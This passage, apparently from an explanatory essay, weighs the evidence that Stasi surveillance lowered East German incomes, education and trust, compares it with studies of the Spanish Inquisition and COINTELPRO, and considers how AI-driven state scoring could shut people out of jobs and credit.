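Heavily watched people also had 0.28 fewer years of education. They were 2.9 percentage points less likely to have vocational training and 5.6 points less likely to work in the job they had trained for. An extra year of schooling typically raises pay by about 10 percent, so the missing schooling could account for half of the lost income.

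D'Acunto and colleagues estimate an income effect of zero in the same panel, with a margin of error from −0.035 to +0.035. Some of the disagreement with Lichter and colleagues may arise because D'Acunto and colleagues study household income, which includes a partner's earnings, and follow people until 2018, when many had retired. They also use no instrument, but Lichter and colleagues still get −0.044 without one, which is outside D'Acunto and colleagues' range.

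The findings on education conflict less. D'Acunto and colleagues find no effect on higher education, and Lichter and colleagues report a fall of 3.4 percentage points in university degrees that is not statistically significant.

### When the losses appeared

In the survey, the withdrawal from politics was visible right after reunification, but the gaps in income and unemployment became significant only by the mid-1990s. Lichter and colleagues see this order as a sign that damaged civic life led to the economic losses.

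The order would look much the same if blocked education had caused the losses. The planned economy had only just ended in 1990. While the state set wages and found work for nearly everyone, neither mistrust nor a missing degree could reduce a person's income much. Both began to reduce income substantially once employers could choose whom to hire and what to pay.

Official records fit the sequence less well than the survey does. In social security data, wages in heavily watched places were already slightly lower in 1992 (by 0.04 SD), and the gap had tripled by 2010. Unemployment in these places was not significantly higher in 1998, but it was by 2010. The records cover whoever lived in a place at the time, so migration could have changed the figures. Still, the records show no sign that the damage was fading 20 years after the Stasi closed.

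The next generation may have lost less income. Among the original respondents' children born in 1974 or later, the effect on income is −0.033 and not significant, compared with about −0.09 for people born between 1945 and 1973. ZEW quotes Siegloch as saying that the consequences are decreasing from generation to generation. The loss could still grow, because the oldest of these children were only 36 when the data end, and a missed promotion lowers income more at 50 than at 30.

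### Whether lost trust explains lost income

If the Stasi made people poorer by damaging civic life, people with the same civic attitudes should earn about the same wherever they lived in 1989. Lichter and colleagues tested this by controlling for their five civic measures, from trust to political engagement. Only some respondents answered all the questions, so the middle column shows the effect for this smaller group before adding the controls.

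| Outcome | All respondents | Smaller group | Smaller group with civic controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (log points) | −0.056 | −0.057 | −0.042 (not significant) |
| Time unemployed (percentage points) | +1.4 | +1.3 (marginal) | +0.5 (not significant) |
| Self-employment (percentage points) | −1.6 | −0.1 (not significant) | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Years of education | −0.28 | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

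Accounting for civic attitudes shrinks the effect on income by only a quarter. The effect is no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't show that civic attitudes explain it. It was barely significant to begin with, because the group had 841 people instead of 1,482, so even a small drop was enough to make it insignificant. The test can't show whether civic attitudes explain the effect on self-employment, because that effect had already disappeared in the smaller group.

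The test also can't establish whether attitudes changed before income did. Trust was measured in 2003 and 2008, while income is averaged over the years from 1991. A man who lost his job in 1993 may have become less trusting as a result. A student whom the Stasi kept out of university may have had lower pay and less interest in politics because of it. In either case, controlling for attitudes would shrink the estimated income effect even if attitudes had no influence on income. Lichter and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and say they would need additional instruments for a stronger test.

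Differences between age groups don't support the idea that surveillance reduced income mainly by reducing trust. People born between 1945 and 1959 had the smallest loss of trust (0.04 SD) and the largest loss of income (0.09 log points). The margins of error are wide, but if mistrust caused most of the income loss, we would expect this group to have lost the least income.

Lichter and colleagues argue that people chose to get less education because they had lost trust, and that direct exclusion by the Stasi mattered less. Their reason is that the loss is largest, at 0.41 years of education, among people born between 1960 and 1973, who were young enough to catch up after reunification. But this pattern fits exclusion at least as well, because the same group was of student age in the 1980s, when the Stasi was refusing study places, and many people of 28 can't easily go back to university.

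Exclusion is unlikely to explain the whole loss of income, though. One SD is 1.4 additional informers per 1,000 people. Suppose that 500 of those 1,000 people work and that a blocked career costs somebody 30 percent of their pay. For average pay to fall by 5.4 percent, 90 of the 500 would need to have blocked careers, or 64 for each additional informer. Even if three people had held each additional informer's position in turn, each of them would need to have blocked about 20 careers. Either many people whom the Stasi never punished also changed how they studied and worked, or the estimated loss of income is too large.

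### Half of the gap between East and West

Lichter and colleagues end their paper with a rough calculation of how much richer East Germans would have been without the Stasi. Getting rid of all informers would lower informer density by 2.84 SD in the average county. If every SD costs 0.056 log points, the total is 0.159, and East German incomes would have been about 17 percent higher. Between 1991 and 2010, West German wages were 39 percent higher than East German ones, so

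share of the wage gap = (e^(0.056 × 2.84) − 1) / 0.39 = 0.17 / 0.39 = 44 percent.

For every 1,000 euros an East German earned, a West German earned 1,390, and without the Stasi the East German would have earned 1,172. The larger estimate of the loss, 0.108 log points, includes people without jobs and implies that income would have been 36 percent higher without the Stasi. That is half of the 72 percent gap in economic output, which is why the Stasi is said to explain "up to around 50 percent" of the difference.

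The result depends heavily on which estimate goes into the formula:

| Income loss per SD (log points) | Where the figure comes from | Gain without the Stasi | Share of wage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | Top of the margin of error | 30% | 78% |
| 0.056 | Main estimate | 17% | 44% |
| 0.044 | Border pairs without the instrument | 13% | 34% |
| 0.019 | Bottom of the margin of error | 5% | 14% |
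| 0 | D'Acunto and colleagues | 0% | 0% |

A bigger difficulty is that every county in the data had informers. Neighbours across a district border differ by about one SD on average, and the calculation extrapolates to a difference almost three times as large. Even in the least watched county, informers made up 0.12 percent of the population, so nearly one of the 2.84 SDs lies outside the data. The true cost was higher than the formula implies if the first few informers in a town did most of the damage, and lower if informers did little harm until there were many of them.

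Comparing counties can also count a transfer as a loss. Suppose a university has one place left and the Stasi prevents Anna from getting it, so Bernd, from the next county, gets it instead. Anna's county becomes poorer and Bernd's richer, and a border design counts the difference as a cost of surveillance. But there was only one place either way, so East Germany as a whole lost only what Anna would have produced beyond what Bernd did. The comparison can understate the loss too, because it leaves out any harm that was the same everywhere, such as the loss of a reform that no manager in the country dared to propose.

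The gap between East and West also has other causes. Besides the pre-war differences already mentioned, the war and the occupying powers affected the two sides differently, as Becker, Mergele and Woessmann point out in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*. Siegloch himself told ZEW that the Stasi alone can't be held responsible. He named the Treuhand, the agency that privatised or closed East Germany's state companies, as another factor, and said solid research on it was still lacking. The estimate of one half is best read as an upper limit, as the words "up to" suggest, and the true share could be far smaller.

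### Saving and borrowing

Surveillance may have changed what people did with their money even if it didn't change how much they had. D'Acunto and colleagues find that people from counties with one standard deviation more informers were 3.6 percentage points more likely to hold fixed-interest savings products, such as time deposits, against an average of 11 percent. Such products were practically the only way to save in the GDR. They were also 3.2 points less likely to have a loan other than a mortgage, against an average of 29 percent. They were somewhat less likely to have a mortgage or own their home, but those results are only marginally significant.

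Fear of risk doesn't seem to be the reason, because both research teams find that people from heavily watched counties were about as willing to take risks as anyone else. D'Acunto and colleagues think surveillance taught people to conform. Many Germans see saving as a virtue and debt as slightly shameful, so someone who has learned not to stand out will save and avoid borrowing. People from heavily watched counties were also more worried about the euro and the eastward expansion of the European Union, which fits a general dislike of the unfamiliar. Another explanation is that people who remember the Stasi may prefer not to reveal their finances to a stranger, which a loan application requires.

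The finding on loans is less stable than the one on savings. The effect shrinks from −3.2 to −0.6 percentage points when D'Acunto and colleagues control for trust. This is probably due to the smaller sample rather than the control, because trust has no relation to borrowing in this calculation. The panel measured trust in only a few years, so including it cuts the sample from about 22,000 observations to 3,700.

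This caution may not have made anyone poorer, since a household without debts is safer when somebody loses a job. But many new businesses begin with a loan, so reluctance to borrow could be one reason people from heavily watched counties were less often self-employed.

### The Spanish Inquisition

The Spanish Inquisition, an older and longer-lived system of informing, provides a second estimate of the income lost to surveillance. The crown founded this network of church courts in 1478, and it enforced Catholic doctrine until 1834. A trial began with a secret denunciation, and most of the evidence came from the accused's relatives and acquaintances. More than a quarter of the trials concerned things people had said or written. Punishments ranged from a warning to burning at the stake, and the courts announced them at large public ceremonies.

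In *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021) collected records of 67,521 Spanish Inquisition trials and estimated that there were about 136,000 in total. That is only around 380 a year across Spain, so the Inquisition worked mainly through fear. They therefore measured persecution by the share of years in which a municipality had at least one trial, rather than by the number of victims. Spain publishes no reliable income figures for small towns, so they estimated income from each municipality's brightness at night in satellite images.

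Spanish municipalities where the Inquisition held trials in more years are poorer, less educated and less trusting today. An increase of one standard deviation, or about six more years with a trial in every 100, is associated with 330 euros less annual income per person and 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations less trust. The share of people who finished secondary school averages 47.5 percent, and it is 2.7 percentage points lower in places with trials in half of all years than in places with none. Drelichman and colleagues calculate that Spain's national income would be 4.1 percent higher if the Inquisition had never existed.

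Unlike the Stasi calculation, this one does not extrapolate entirely beyond the data, because about half of Spain's municipalities have no recorded trials. But these are mostly small places, and some of them probably had trials whose records are lost. The national figure also depends on how much weight cities get. Drelichman and colleagues weight municipalities by population to calculate it. Their main estimate, which weights all municipalities equally, would have given a loss of about 10 percent.

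Drelichman and colleagues argue that the Inquisition chose richer places, not ones that were already poor, because it funded itself through fines and confiscated property. They used hospitals, most of which date from the early sixteenth century, as a sign of early wealth in 710 Castilian municipalities. Persecution was five times as intense in municipalities with a hospital. When they control for hospitals, the estimated effect of persecution on income shrinks by a third but remains significant.

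That answer raises another objection. The places that had hospitals are now poorer than their population would predict. The Inquisition may have ruined them, but prosperous towns can also decline because trade moves elsewhere. In that case, the Inquisition would just have happened to visit the towns with the most wealth to lose. Drelichman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't strictly establish cause and effect.

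The Inquisition combined surveillance with even more other kinds of repression than East Germany did, since it also banned books, seized property and killed people. It especially distrusted educated people, which gave families a reason not to educate their children. In both countries, places where people informed on each other more have less schooling and less trust, and neither study can separate the effect of schooling on income from the effect of trust.

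### Exclusion by software

An East German could lose income because people stopped trusting each other, because the Stasi blocked an education or career, or because fewer people started businesses. AI monitoring would affect each of these causes differently.

If surveillance erodes trust because informers betray people, replacing informers with software would preserve trust and avoid the income loss that distrust causes. That might be only a small part of the total loss. Taken at face value, the test with civic controls shows that all five civic measures together account for only a quarter of the income loss, and software monitoring would still discourage the political activity that some of those measures record.

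The second link needs no informers. The Stasi needed a report, an officer to read it and a cooperative admissions office to keep a student out of university. A state with a score for every citizen could have the admissions software reject the application. Employers and banks could use the same score, which would make the score much harder to escape.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one suitable applicant in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. A suitable applicant who applies to all ten has a one in ten billion chance of being rejected by every one. If all ten buy the same score and so make the same mistakes, the chance is one in ten. In a workforce of eight million, that would shut 800,000 people out of work they could do, even though no employer had become stricter.

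None of the historical studies measures exclusion of this kind, but one paper, *Quantifying Privacy*, estimates how surveillance records can affect incomes in a job market where employers check them. It examines COINTELPRO, a covert programme in which the FBI, the American federal police, watched Black organisations until about 1971. It estimates that the programme widened the income gap between Black and white Americans by 7.4 log points in the targeted cities. The loss is concentrated in occupations where employers often run background checks, and it was still growing in 2021.

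An effect that keeps growing for 50 years is concerning, but it is also a reason to suspect other causes. The FBI presumably chose cities with large and active Black organisations, and those cities may have suffered more from factory closures or mass imprisonment in the following decades. Imprisonment would also hurt people's prospects most in jobs with background checks, regardless of what the FBI had recorded. Still, the proposed mechanism is plausible. Unlike the Stasi's power over careers, which ended when the Stasi closed, it can outlast the agency, because private companies that have copied its records can keep using them to deny people jobs.

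AI-enabled monitoring could raise or lower incomes through its effect on self-employment. IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, a summary of the 2015 version of the Stasi study, links low self-employment to distrust of clients and trading partners. Software can partly replace that trust. A lender who can check a stranger's payment history doesn't have to know her family, so a shopkeeper with no connections may get her first loan. But if the state can also cut off her credit because of something she wrote to a friend, putting her savings into a shop becomes riskier than taking a salaried job.

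The loss to a country's income from AI monitoring would depend mostly on how people respond when the software leaves them alone. If a system wrongly excluded one percent of the population from all paid work, it would be a catastrophe for them, but national income would fall by only about one percent. The Inquisition tried a few hundred people a year. If it cost Spain four percent of its income, most of that loss came from the many more people who saw what happened and avoided reading, studying or trading in ways that might attract attention. Rejecting people through an undisclosed score may frighten fewer of the others than public burnings did, unless they work out why their neighbours can no longer get jobs.
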